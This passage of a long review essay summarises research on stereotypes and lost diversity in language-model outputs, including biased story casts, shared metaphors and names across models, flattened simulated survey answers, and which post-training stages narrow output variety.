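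Every model made harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside roughly 200 harmless ones, such as old people being retired. All 23 models tied non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries. Twelve tied Jewish characters to finance, and ten made wealthy characters Jewish disproportionately often. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better, and models with higher user ratings had slightly more harmful associations, though this correlation was weak.

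These counts depend on the threshold, because a trait that more than half of all characters share can never reach a lift of 2. If women make up 60% of the characters, even a job held only by women has a lift of 1.67 towards "woman", so a general surplus of women can hide a stereotyped job from this test. The test also examines traits two at a time, so it can't isolate larger combinations. In English, for instance, the models had harmful associations for Christians that seemed to come from stories about working-class Latin American immigrants. The count listed these associations under religion, although they also involved class and origin.

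Harmful associations varied strongly by language, and about half of a typical model's appeared in no more than two of the ten languages. In English stories, Latin American immigrants were disproportionately uneducated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that led the models to set stories in developing countries. British raters may not recognise a stereotype that is familiar in India or Ukraine, so the true number of harmful associations in languages other than English could be higher.

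Le Jeune and colleagues also tried adding instructions to the request. Asking for diverse and inclusive characters left about as many harmful associations as adding no instruction, but forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced them. Asking for diversity affected who appeared without reliably breaking the links between characters' identities and what they did, which is fairly direct evidence that a balanced cast does not by itself remove stereotypes.

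The models were also worse at recognising some stereotypes than others. When they rated the same associations, their ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.62). They rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, but rated those about education, income, religion and immigration as less harmful. If developers use models to judge stories during training, stereotypes about class and origin are the most likely to remain. This would fit the uneven correction in the job stories, where the doctor changed from a man to a woman but the carpenter was still a man.

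### Equal treatment by giving everyone the same trait

A model can also treat groups equally by making everybody alike. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish stereotype bias, where a model consistently attaches a trait to a particular group, from deviation bias, where the proportions in its output differ from those in the real population. They had four models from 2024 invent profiles of people, giving either an explicit label such as "Hispanic male" or only a name.

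When GPT-4o mini was given a person's gender, it made every man and woman politically liberal. This avoided a gender stereotype but left no conservatives. Cohere's Command R+ produced more political variety, but the variety followed ethnic lines. It made 60% of white people conservative, compared with 16% of Hispanic people, 2% of Asian people and none of the Black people. Each figure comes from 50 profiles, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between white people and the other groups is far too large to be due to chance.

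The two errors need different corrections. More varied politics would bring GPT-4o mini's cast closer to the real population, but if the added conservatives were all white men, the change would create a stereotype that the model had avoided.

Uniformity can also affect some groups more than others. In *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024), researchers had an early version of ChatGPT write texts about people of different ethnicities and genders and compared how similar the texts were within each group. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled one another more than texts about white Americans did. Texts about women were also more alike than texts about men, though by a smaller margin. A cast with equal numbers from each group could therefore still have more variety among its white characters than among the others. The model is now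 several generations old, but the finding agrees with the narrow range of roles that Nguyen and colleagues found for characters from poorer countries.

### More women, described in the same way

In *More of the Same* (2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues examined how descriptions change when the number of women rises. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for a persona or a biography of someone in each of 63 occupations. Like Chen and colleagues, they found more women than the labour statistics would predict, with little change for plumbers, carpenters and technicians. GPT-4o mini wrote more women than GPT-3.5 did.

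To compare the descriptions, they first found the words that were significantly more common for women than for men in the same occupation, and vice versa. Comparing within an occupation prevents words like "hospital" from counting as feminine just because most nurses are women. They then built two reference lists from requests that did specify a gender, one of words distinctive of women and one of words distinctive of men. The distance from a set of words A to a reference list B is

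d(A, B) = average over the words in A of [1 − cosine with the closest word in B]

and the score for a set of words is its distance from the women's list minus its distance from the men's. If the words used for women are on average 0.3 from the women's list and 0.5 from the men's, the score is −0.2. If the models described men and women alike, both sets of words would get about the same score.

A balanced cast did not remove the stereotypes. After the researchers removed pronouns, the words all three models used for women were closer to the women's list, and the words they used for men were closer to the men's. Words about care, empathy, mental health, the environment and appearance were mostly distinctive of women, and the models also gave men and women different sports. Contrary to an old stereotype, words about family were more often distinctive of men, which Mickel and colleagues think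 could be another sign of deliberate correction.

The score is limited as evidence of harm. It shows that a model describes women in much the same way whether or not the request mentions gender, but harmless differences between its descriptions of women and men could produce the same result. The researchers relied on their own reading of the words to identify stereotypes. They also excluded occupations in which fewer than 10% of the personas were of one gender, so the score doesn't cover the jobs with the greatest gender imbalance.

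Still, the results show how a larger number of women can spread a stereotype. Suppose 20% of the women in a model's biographies get a remark about their appearance. If the share of women rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, such remarks rise from 6 to 14 per 100 biographies. In fact, the gendered wording became somewhat stronger on average between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The number of women can therefore rise without the descriptions of women and men becoming more alike, although a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways can't show that adding women made the descriptions worse.

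The character traits in a request also affect the gender of the characters in the story. For *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues collected 148,082 simple children's stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three versions of DeepSeek-R1. Some requests included traits that, according to psychological research, people associate with men, such as assertiveness, or with women, such as empathy. For each story, the researchers subtracted the female share of gendered words from the male share.

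When the request named no traits, GPT-4o's average gap was 0.43, so about 72% of its gendered words were male. One feminine-stereotyped trait reduced this to about 61%, and one masculine-stereotyped trait raised it to about 76%. The traits also moved the other models in the expected directions, except for the smallest DeepSeek model, which started close to balance and shifted slightly towards men with either kind of trait. So a children's story about empathy had more women than one about assertiveness, but on average GPT-4o still used more male words in both. These male-dominated stories resemble the talking-animal stories that Finkley and colleagues studied more than the job stories full of women.

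Masoudian and colleagues conclude that combining several traits of the same kind intensifies the effect. This holds for pairs of feminine traits in most of the models, but with six traits the shifts were generally smaller than with one. The measure counts words across the whole story without checking which character has the trait, so a story about an aggressive boy and one about a boy who meets an aggressive girl could get the same score.

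### What changes when the request changes

All these results come from particular requests, and some critics doubt that bias tests predict much about ordinary use. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared three standard measures of gender bias in occupations, based on the short tests common in benchmarks, which they call trick tests, with similar measures of longer, more realistic outputs. These outputs were bedtime stories, user personas and exercises for people learning English. Results on the short tests did not predict results on the longer outputs, and picking the model with the best score on a short test identified the least biased model in realistic use no more often than chance.

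Le Jeune and colleagues report that Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, yet the version they tested still produced harmful associations in its stories. This gap between test scores and writing matters most when sentence-pair tests, such as those of Yahia and colleagues, are used to predict what a model will write. It matters little for the findings on roles, nationality and description, because those come from stories and biographies. It matters more for the political profiles, since choosing one of three political labels is much closer to a short test than to a story.

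A different problem is sensitivity to wording. Gao and Kreiss found that small changes in wording could move about half of the probability from one pronoun to another. Longer outputs have the same problem. In the profiles that Wang and colleagues collected, Command R+ made 70% of people conservative when the request called them male, but 24.6% when it gave only a man's name. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 90% of people conservative when the request labelled them as baby boomers, but 26% when it gave only names typical of that generation.

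A name can also suggest traits the researcher didn't intend. When names stood in for ethnicity, GPT-4o mini made 80% of the people with white names Jewish and 46% of those with Black names Muslim, probably because of the religious associations of the particular names on the list. The same could happen in any study that infers ethnicity from names, including that of Shieh and colleagues, where "Ahmed" suggests a religion and perhaps recent immigration as well as an ethnic group.

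The exact figures are therefore the least reliable results, including the share of conservatives, the 61-to-1 ratio for foreign characters and the gender gap in children's stories. In GPT-4o, that gap fell from 0.43 to 0.28 when the request included any single trait. Differences between groups are more reliable. Command R+ made men conservative more often than women with both labels and names, even though using labels instead of names nearly tripled the percentage for men and roughly quadrupled it for women.

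The same reasoning applies to the stereotypes in *StereoTales*. An association that appears in only one or two languages may depend on a particular translation or on places associated with those languages. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, including those between poverty and disability and between administrative support jobs and women. Native speakers translated every request separately, so quirks of English wording can't explain these. The evidence for the gendered descriptions in *More of the Same* is narrower. It comes from three models and two kinds of request, both in English.

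The findings on who helps whom are strong for the models of 2023 because they recur across five models and dozens of scenarios, but every unequal request put an American helper first. There is much less evidence on roles for newer models. GPT-4.1 Nano gave characters in need a foreign nationality less often than its predecessors, but the search behind this result covered only country names and words like "Mexican", so it would have missed a struggling student called Maria if no country was mentioned.

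## How uniform model outputs are across tasks and across models

A model's outputs can resemble one another, and they can also resemble the outputs of other models. If each model repeats itself but the models differ, people who use different models still get different answers, whereas if the models are also alike, switching between them adds little variety. Researchers have measured both kinds of similarity not only in the gender and ethnicity of characters but also in metaphors, plots, names, book reviews, computer programs and survey answers.

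### Open-ended requests from real users

The best-known of these studies is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 requests that each have many good answers. The team selected them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Of these requests, 58% ask for creative writing and 15.2% ask for ideas.

They put 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and describe 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at a temperature of 1 and with top-p at 0.9. The mean pairwise cosine similarity within a set of 50 answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to allow more variety, at a temperature of 2, but 61.2% of the similarities still exceeded 0.8.

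Those figures describe each model's similarity to itself. Between two different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Qwen-Max, another Chinese model, and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen series both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The identical motto is weaker evidence than the shared iPhone phrases, because the two Qwen models probably share much of their training.

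For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 that the 25 models had written, and counted how many models they came from. The average was about eight, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own characteristic answer.

The same team collected 31,250 human ratings of the answers, with 25 people judging each item. Scoring models agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is automatic, because a correlation shrinks when the ratings hardly vary. But if scoring models do give different scores to answers that people like equally, training on those scores could favour some of these answers over others.

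### How similar are two different ideas?

The random pairs' similarity of 0.1 is an easy baseline for judging the 0.8 similarity between answers to the same request. An answer about a new religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no topic, vocabulary or format, while any two sensible answers to one request share all three. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, sought a harder comparison by taking the original answers of 43 models and pairing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

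The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea, and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Much of the similarity in the original study could therefore come from answering the same question. Not all of it does, because 61.2% of that study's pairs still exceeded 0.8 under min-p, which is roughly two to three times as many. A model's own style may account for some of this gap, since the 61.2% compares answers by one model, while the different-idea pairs come from a pool of 43 models.

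The count of eight models also lacks a proper comparison, because nobody knows what it would be for 25 human writers. If the 25 models were completely interchangeable, each would have roughly a (24/25)^50 chance, or 13%, of having none of the 50 most similar answers, so about 22 models would appear among those answers. If the models were fully distinct, only one would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that the models are neither interchangeable nor fully distinct.

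The two teams disagree most visibly about the answers to "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled what each answer compared time to, without using embeddings. They found that 90.2% of the original models' answers used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.5% used a river.

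The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but correcting it makes the answers look more uniform. Among the newer models' answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Time, however, was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, which also included love, food and the internet. Over all 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the newer models are no more varied by this measure.

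Jiang and colleagues have since softened their wording. They now describe the groups as regions that stand out on the map, and the random pairs as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline.

### Compared with people

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so perhaps most human writers would too. In that case the models would be reproducing a human habit, and no variety would have been lost. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to answer three of the requests, but they discarded the data because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

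It is fairer to compare a popular model with many people who answer once each than with one person who answers many times, because the model answers requests that would otherwise go to many different writers. One person who had to write 50 metaphors about time, with no memory of the earlier ones, might be very repetitive too.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) makes that comparison for 23 models, with about three people answering each request. Answers by different people had an average similarity of 65.7 on a scale where identical answers score 100. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 scored higher than that, as did all ten pairings of model families, the lowest of which scored 71.7. This is direct evidence that different models' answers resemble one another more than different people's do. It also supports part of the sceptics' case, since people's answers to the same request are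 already fairly similar by this measure. The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain because so few people answered each request, and because people's answers vary in length and formality, which changes an embedding even when the idea is the same.

One-word answers avoid that problem because a program can match them exactly. In 28 of the 96 categories that Parikh tested, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies from all 105 models. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, "hammer" 95% for tools and "rose" 92% for flowers. When models were asked just to pick a word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity". Oak led just as clearly when models could answer at any length, so the one-word limit didn't cause this.

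Parikh then compared the models' answers in 20 categories with a survey from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed members of each category, counting only the first item each student listed. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. Only 31% of the students listed oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but it was only 3 of the models' 828 fruit answers.

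These totals combine repetition within each model with agreement between models. To measure agreement alone, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer got 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. This method exaggerates the contrast a little, because a model's vote is its most frequent answer in eight replies, while a student's is a single reply. The earlier comparison of 69% with 36% avoids this problem, since picking one reply at random from each model would give the same 69% on average.

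One of the exceptions shows that people can also give very uniform answers. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 replies and spread the rest over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students all lived in one country, which gave them an obvious first answer. A more varied group of people would probably have widened the gap in most other categories. Another limitation of the survey is that the students were starting a list, not choosing a single example.

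Models that avoid the favourite often agree on the second choice. Of the condiments other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. Parikh measures how typical a model is by its surprisal, the average of

−log₂ (share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer's surprisal is 1 bit if it makes up half of the other models' replies and 2 bits if it makes up a quarter, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, at 5.30. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tend to be more typical than their predecessors, but several recent Claude models are less typical. When small and large models are considered separately, there is no clear trend across the major companies. Reasoning before answering made the answers of 22 out of 25 models more typical. Average surprisal fell from 2.10 bits to 1.54,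 which makes an answer about one and a half times as likely to match another model's.

People's answers aren't always more varied than models' answers. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the words in both across three consumer scenarios. People used a broad and fairly even vocabulary, but repeated words dominated their answers about as much as they did in the average set of model answers, apparently because people share common associations with travel destinations. Gemini 2.5 produced more varied text than ChatGPT 4.1 or Grok 4.1. These results are based on word counts, so they don't show whether the ideas were equally varied.

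### Plots that come back in pieces

Two stories can share a plot without sharing many words, so word counts and exact matching won't detect the similarity. Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) begin *Echoes in AI* with Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", in which a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give up and turns away. The researchers gave GPT-4 the first part of the story and collected 100 endings. None resembled Kafka's. In 50 endings the policeman tells the man to take the second left, in 18 he tells him to take the second right, and 16 mention a bakery as a landmark.

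To measure such repetition, they took 50 stories that people had posted on Reddit before 2019 and 50 summaries of television episodes from 2023. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B wrote their own versions from the same openings. The researchers cut every story into segments of 30 or 50 words. At each cut, they had a model continue the story 20 times from that point, and GPT-4 then checked whether a later segment's events turned up in those continuations. If they turned up in a share p of the continuations, the segment scored

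−ln p

averaged over the earlier cuts, with the most weight on the earliest. A segment that recurs in 10 of 20 continuations scores 0.69, and one that recurs once scores 3.0. A high score therefore means an unusual plot.

The human stories scored much higher than the models' stories on both collections. Llama's stories, for instance, scored more than 6 points lower. The size of that gap is partly arbitrary, because the logarithm of zero is infinite and a segment that never recurs needs a substitute value. Such segments are given a score of 13.82, which corresponds to a probability of one in a million, although 20 continuations can't distinguish that from one in a hundred. The average mostly reflects how many segments never recurred, and the human and model stories still differ greatly on that measure.

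Checking every story against a model's own continuations is also unfair, because a human story comes from outside the model and might look unusual even if 20 other people would have written something similar. The cross-model test partly addresses this. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for Llama's stories, those stories also came from outside the model, yet their scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. The plots were therefore common to both models. The study doesn't show how often people write stories similar to one another's.

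The method for detecting a shared plot seems sound. On 20 pairs of segments, GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.85 with those of four people, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity. Xu and colleagues' scores also agreed moderately (0.55) with how surprising readers found each segment. The weaker result for embeddings is a reason to be cautious about the similarity figures in *Artificial Hivemind*, which depend entirely on embeddings.

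*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites the study for a 7- to 9-fold gap in plot diversity, but those figures are percentage points on a separate measure of pacing, which records how sharply a story becomes predictable after a surprise.

### Names, and a way to vary them

Names are easier to count than plots. The character-name study collected 44,782 stories with 88,919 named characters, written by 20 models in four languages from text or pictures. Its measure is the probability that two characters picked at random have the same name:

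Σ c(c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of characters and c is how many of them have a particular name. If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the result is 3 × 2 / (10 × 9), or 6.7%. With ordinary requests, the average over models was 7.3%, about what one would get by drawing from 14 equally common names.

This repetition occurs within a single model. The overused names differ somewhat between models and between languages, with Elara typical of Google's Gemma models and Elias of some others. Switching models may therefore replace one stock name with another, whereas the plots varied less between models. There is no matching collision rate for human fiction, but Hamilton and Mimno's comparison with published novels makes it unlikely that these names reflect ordinary human taste.

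Forbidding a list of overused names didn't solve the problem. The models moved to other names and repeated those instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. A better method separates the naming from the writing. The model first writes the story with placeholders for the characters. It then proposes five sets of names and states a probability for each. A program gives each set a penalty s based on how often its names have appeared, either in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch, and draws a set with a weight of

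p · e^(−λs)

where p is the stated probability and λ controls how much repetition counts. Suppose λ is 20, and the model gives a set with Elara a probability of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.10, and a fresher set 0.4 and 0.01. The weights are 0.081 and 0.327, so the fresher set wins about 80% of the time.

The full method reduced the average collision rate from 7.3% to 0.4%, the rate expected if names were drawn from about 250 equally common ones, and the names remained about as natural as before. Asking for several sets and drawing one cut the rate by 89% on its own, and adding the penalty raised the reduction to 95%. The method needs more calls than an ordinary request, one to write the story and others to name the characters. It changes only the names and leaves other details, such as a character's job as a lighthouse keeper, as they were.

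### Narrower than the text the models learned from

Comparing a model's outputs with its likely training data tests whether the model has lost variety it had the chance to learn. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for book reviews and computer programs, using models that are now old. They define generative monoculture as a model's outputs varying less than the human-written source text on some attribute, such as how positive a review is.

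One study compared ten reader reviews from Goodreads for each of 742 books with up to ten reviews of the same book from each model. A classifier marked each review as positive or negative. All the human reviews were positive for 2.8% of the books, compared with 82.1% for Llama 2 Chat and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Telling the GPT models to write as particular people lowered their figure only to about 98%. The models also covered a narrower range of topics for each book than the human reviewers did.

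Wu and colleagues took 100 easy programming problems and, for each, compared 20 correct human solutions with 20 correct solutions by GPT-4 and 20 by Claude 3 Sonnet. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions to any problem, but a great deal among the models' solutions. The models also used fewer kinds of algorithm.

The narrowing had benefits here. The models' attempts were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and their programs ran faster and used less memory. Losing slow programs is also less of a concern than losing hostile reviews. But removing wrong answers doesn't explain the loss of variety, because the comparison included only correct programs. Using the same solution in many products could also spread the same security flaw.

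Companies keep their models' training data secret, so it can't be confirmed that the data includes Goodreads reviews or programming solutions. Wu and colleagues think it probably includes both because they are so widely available. Even if that is wrong, the results still show how the models compare with people.

### Survey answers from imaginary people

Some researchers and companies now use models in place of survey respondents, for example by telling a model to answer as a Black woman or as someone born in the 1950s. Lost variety matters greatly here because surveys are meant to find out how people differ.

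*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared such answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Most of its nine questions called for free-text answers, on subjects such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in America. It collected 100 answers per group from people and 100 from each of four models from 2023, including GPT-4. The measures of variety included the share of phrases that occur only once, the average distance between embeddings, and the number of different positions after sorting the answers into categories.

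The models' answers varied too little within a group, which the researchers call flattening. Raising the temperature reduced the flattening, but the answers still varied less than people's did. The human baseline is unusually well matched, because people from the same group answered the same questions. The study measures sameness within a model and doesn't test whether two models flatten a group in the same way.

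Their explanation is less convincing than their measurements. They argue that training discourages a wide range of answers because it penalises a model for anything but the most likely text. But a base model does best when it matches the proportions in its training text, as the average penalty for "he" and "she" showed. A perfectly trained base model should therefore preserve the variety of opinions within a group, provided that the text shows who holds which opinion.

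The researchers' second point is that this condition often fails. People writing on the web seldom state their race or disability, and those who mention a group may well be outsiders. The researchers tested this by asking people to answer as members of groups they didn't belong to. On the question about life as a member of a group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 wrote as a person with impaired vision and dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border. If models base the content of their answers on a label in this way, their answers for everyone with that label will sound alike.

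### Counting only the good answers

Variety is easy to produce if quality doesn't matter, since random words are more varied than any story. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only differences between acceptable answers. It compares base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 with versions post-trained in different ways.

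Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and the programs were checked automatically. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors, and two programs were different if they produced different results. Suppose one model writes 8 working programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28, of which 14 are different. The second repeats itself far more, but it gives the user 14 different working programs instead of 8.

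Models trained with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning produced more distinct working programs than base models or models with only supervised fine-tuning, because many more of their programs worked. Among working programs alone, however, they had more duplicates than the models with only supervised fine-tuning.

Stories have no such automatic check, so for 100 Reddit prompts GPT-4.1 mini rated both the quality V of each story and the similarity of each pair. A pair's score was

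V₁ × V₂ × (1 − similarity)

Multiplying by quality twice strongly affects the score. If one model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, a pair scores 0.20. If another model's stories have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6, a pair scores 0.32, although its stories differ only half as much. The preference-tuned models again scored higher with this weighting, but without it their stories were clearly more alike than those of models with only supervised fine-tuning.

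The weighted score is the better guide for a writer who wants five usable ideas, but it is a poor measure of which characters and plots are missing, because a model can score highly with polished stories about the same few people. The quality ratings may also favour the style of tuned models, since language models tend to give higher ratings to text that resembles their own. Shypula and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that preference tuning makes a model less useful for creative work, but their unweighted results are consistent with the claim that it makes the stories more alike.

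### Where there is a baseline

Repetition is a loss of diversity only if people, or the training data, offer more. By that standard the evidence differs by subject:

| Subject | Baseline | Within one model | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat requests | No human answers | Very similar, but no measured loss | Very similar, but no measured loss |
| Requests in several languages | About three people per request | No human equivalent | Narrower than people |
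| One-word answers | American students | Narrower in the pooled answers | Favourites agree more than people's |
| Plots | Human stories, checked against model continuations | Far more repetition | Nearly as much, for two models |
| Character names | Novels, for a few names only | High collision rate, no human rate | Stock names partly differ |
| Book reviews | Goodreads | Narrower | Several models, all leaning positive |
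| Programs | Correct human solutions | Narrower, but faster programs | Not compared directly |
| Survey answers | People from the same groups | Narrower than people | Not compared directly |

The evidence on plots is the most relevant to stories, but it comes from two models that have since been replaced. The evidence on one-word answers and river metaphors includes models from 2026, so the sameness has probably not disappeared, although neither task involves a plot. The high similarity between responses to Infinity-Chat requests is well established, and an independent test on newer models also found it. Without human answers to the same requests, we can't tell how much of that similarity is a loss of diversity.

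## Does the narrowing begin with the web text or with later training?

Researchers can compare any assistant with the base model its developers started from, without needing human writers as a baseline. If the base model gives varied answers and the assistant doesn't, the variety disappeared during post-training. Researchers have found this in several studies and attribute the sameness to post-training. Other researchers reply that base models already strongly favour some answers, but that this only shows once a model answers requests the way an assistant does.

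Developers would need different remedies in the two cases. More varied training examples should prevent the favourites if post-training creates them, but would help much less if they come from the web text, because almost any examples that taught the model to answer requests would also bring out the favourites.

### Base models are harder to predict

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built on it: Meta's own Llama-Instruct and three models from successive stages of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 answers. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, while all the assistants chose 7 far too often. By a standard measure, the assistants' answers were about ten or more times further from an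 even spread than the base model's.

Like the assistants, people who try to be random favour 7 and avoid repeating themselves. A truly random list of ten such numbers most often contains three repeats, as the larger base model's lists did, but the assistants' lists most often contained none. The base model also chose 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so in this test later training strengthened an existing preference.

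The models also played two games against a program that could see each model's probabilities. In hide and seek, the program searched whichever of seven places the model was most likely to choose. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for the models with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

| Player | Hide and seek | Rock paper scissors |
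|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 71.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 51.0 | −15.0 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 6.2 | −21.3 |
| Tülu 3 after preference optimisation | −30.2 | −34.0 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −38.0 | −50.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most in hide and seek, while preference optimisation reduced it the most in rock paper scissors. Reinforcement learning had little effect in either game. So even with one base model and one training recipe, the stage that narrows the output most depends on the task.

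In the last test, which was closer to creative writing, people compared four-line poems by the base model and two of the assistants on four everyday topics. Raters found the base model's poems the most original on every topic but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Preference optimisation trains models on judgements like these, so it could easily reduce originality without anyone intending it. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic.

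### Which stage of post-training?

Early studies mostly attributed the narrowing to the training stages that use ratings. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning after reinforcement learning from human ratings than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A test of whether the summaries contradicted one another found no difference. The team also saw no meaningful difference on general instructions, though they suspect that their measures don't suit long answers. They didn't measure the base model, so we can't tell from their results how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

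Under the sharpening formula, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model should preserve more of that model's variety, but in their experiment it reduced the variety.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, also attribute the narrowing to preference training. They used prompts or higher temperatures to make models with seven billion parameters imitate 150 different people, then asked each simulated person twice for the colour that goes with each of 199 words. They measured diversity by how much closer one person's two answers were to each other than to a different person's answers. Real people scored 15.82, and no model came near that. Preference-trained models scored about 0.5 lower than comparable models without preference training.

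In a second test, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. The researchers used these judgements to estimate the probability that a population has more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the models' figure by about eight points.

These results support a weaker conclusion than the study's title, which says that alignment reduces conceptual diversity. In the colour test, the drop in diversity from preference training is tiny compared with the gap between models and people, so most of that gap must have existed before that training. The study's only true base model gave too many invalid answers to include, so the comparison can't show whether the gap began with the web text or with supervised fine-tuning.

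In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared three training routes for Olmo 3 7B, all starting from the same base model. The Think route trains the model to write out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct route trains it to answer directly. The RL-Zero route goes straight to reinforcement learning, without training on examples or preferences first. They sampled 16 answers per request on 15 tasks and measured variety as 1 minus the average cosine similarity. The table gives the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

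| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The researchers attribute the difference to the training examples, which came from only two teacher models for Think but from a wider range of sources for Instruct. Instruct's supervised fine-tuning began from the Think copy, and on a typical task it restored about 40% of the variety that copy had lost. Preference optimisation then removed much of what was left. Someone who studied only the Instruct route could therefore attribute more of the loss to preference optimisation than someone who studied only Think. Yet both routes ended with about a third of the original variety, so the wider range of examples delayed the loss without preventing it.

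For stories, the effective number of different texts among the 16 fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 on both routes. The vocabulary of the Think stories became more varied at the same time, so the models were telling similar stories in different words. A judging model preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the base model's variety may have come from bad stories. On tasks with checkable answers, the share of the loss of variety that remained when only correct answers were counted ranged from under 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the variety of the base model's stories, but their stories were no better, so this doesn't show that a model can learn to write well without narrowing.

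Other studies also disagree about the stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference optimisation destroyed it. When Parikh put his one-word requests to the larger Olmo model, the effective number of answers per category fell from about nine in the base model to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning, then only to 2.2 and 2.1 in later stages. Part of the first drop occurs because base models often continue a request without answering it. The choice of measure also matters. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-word probabilities from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

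### What the format alone can do

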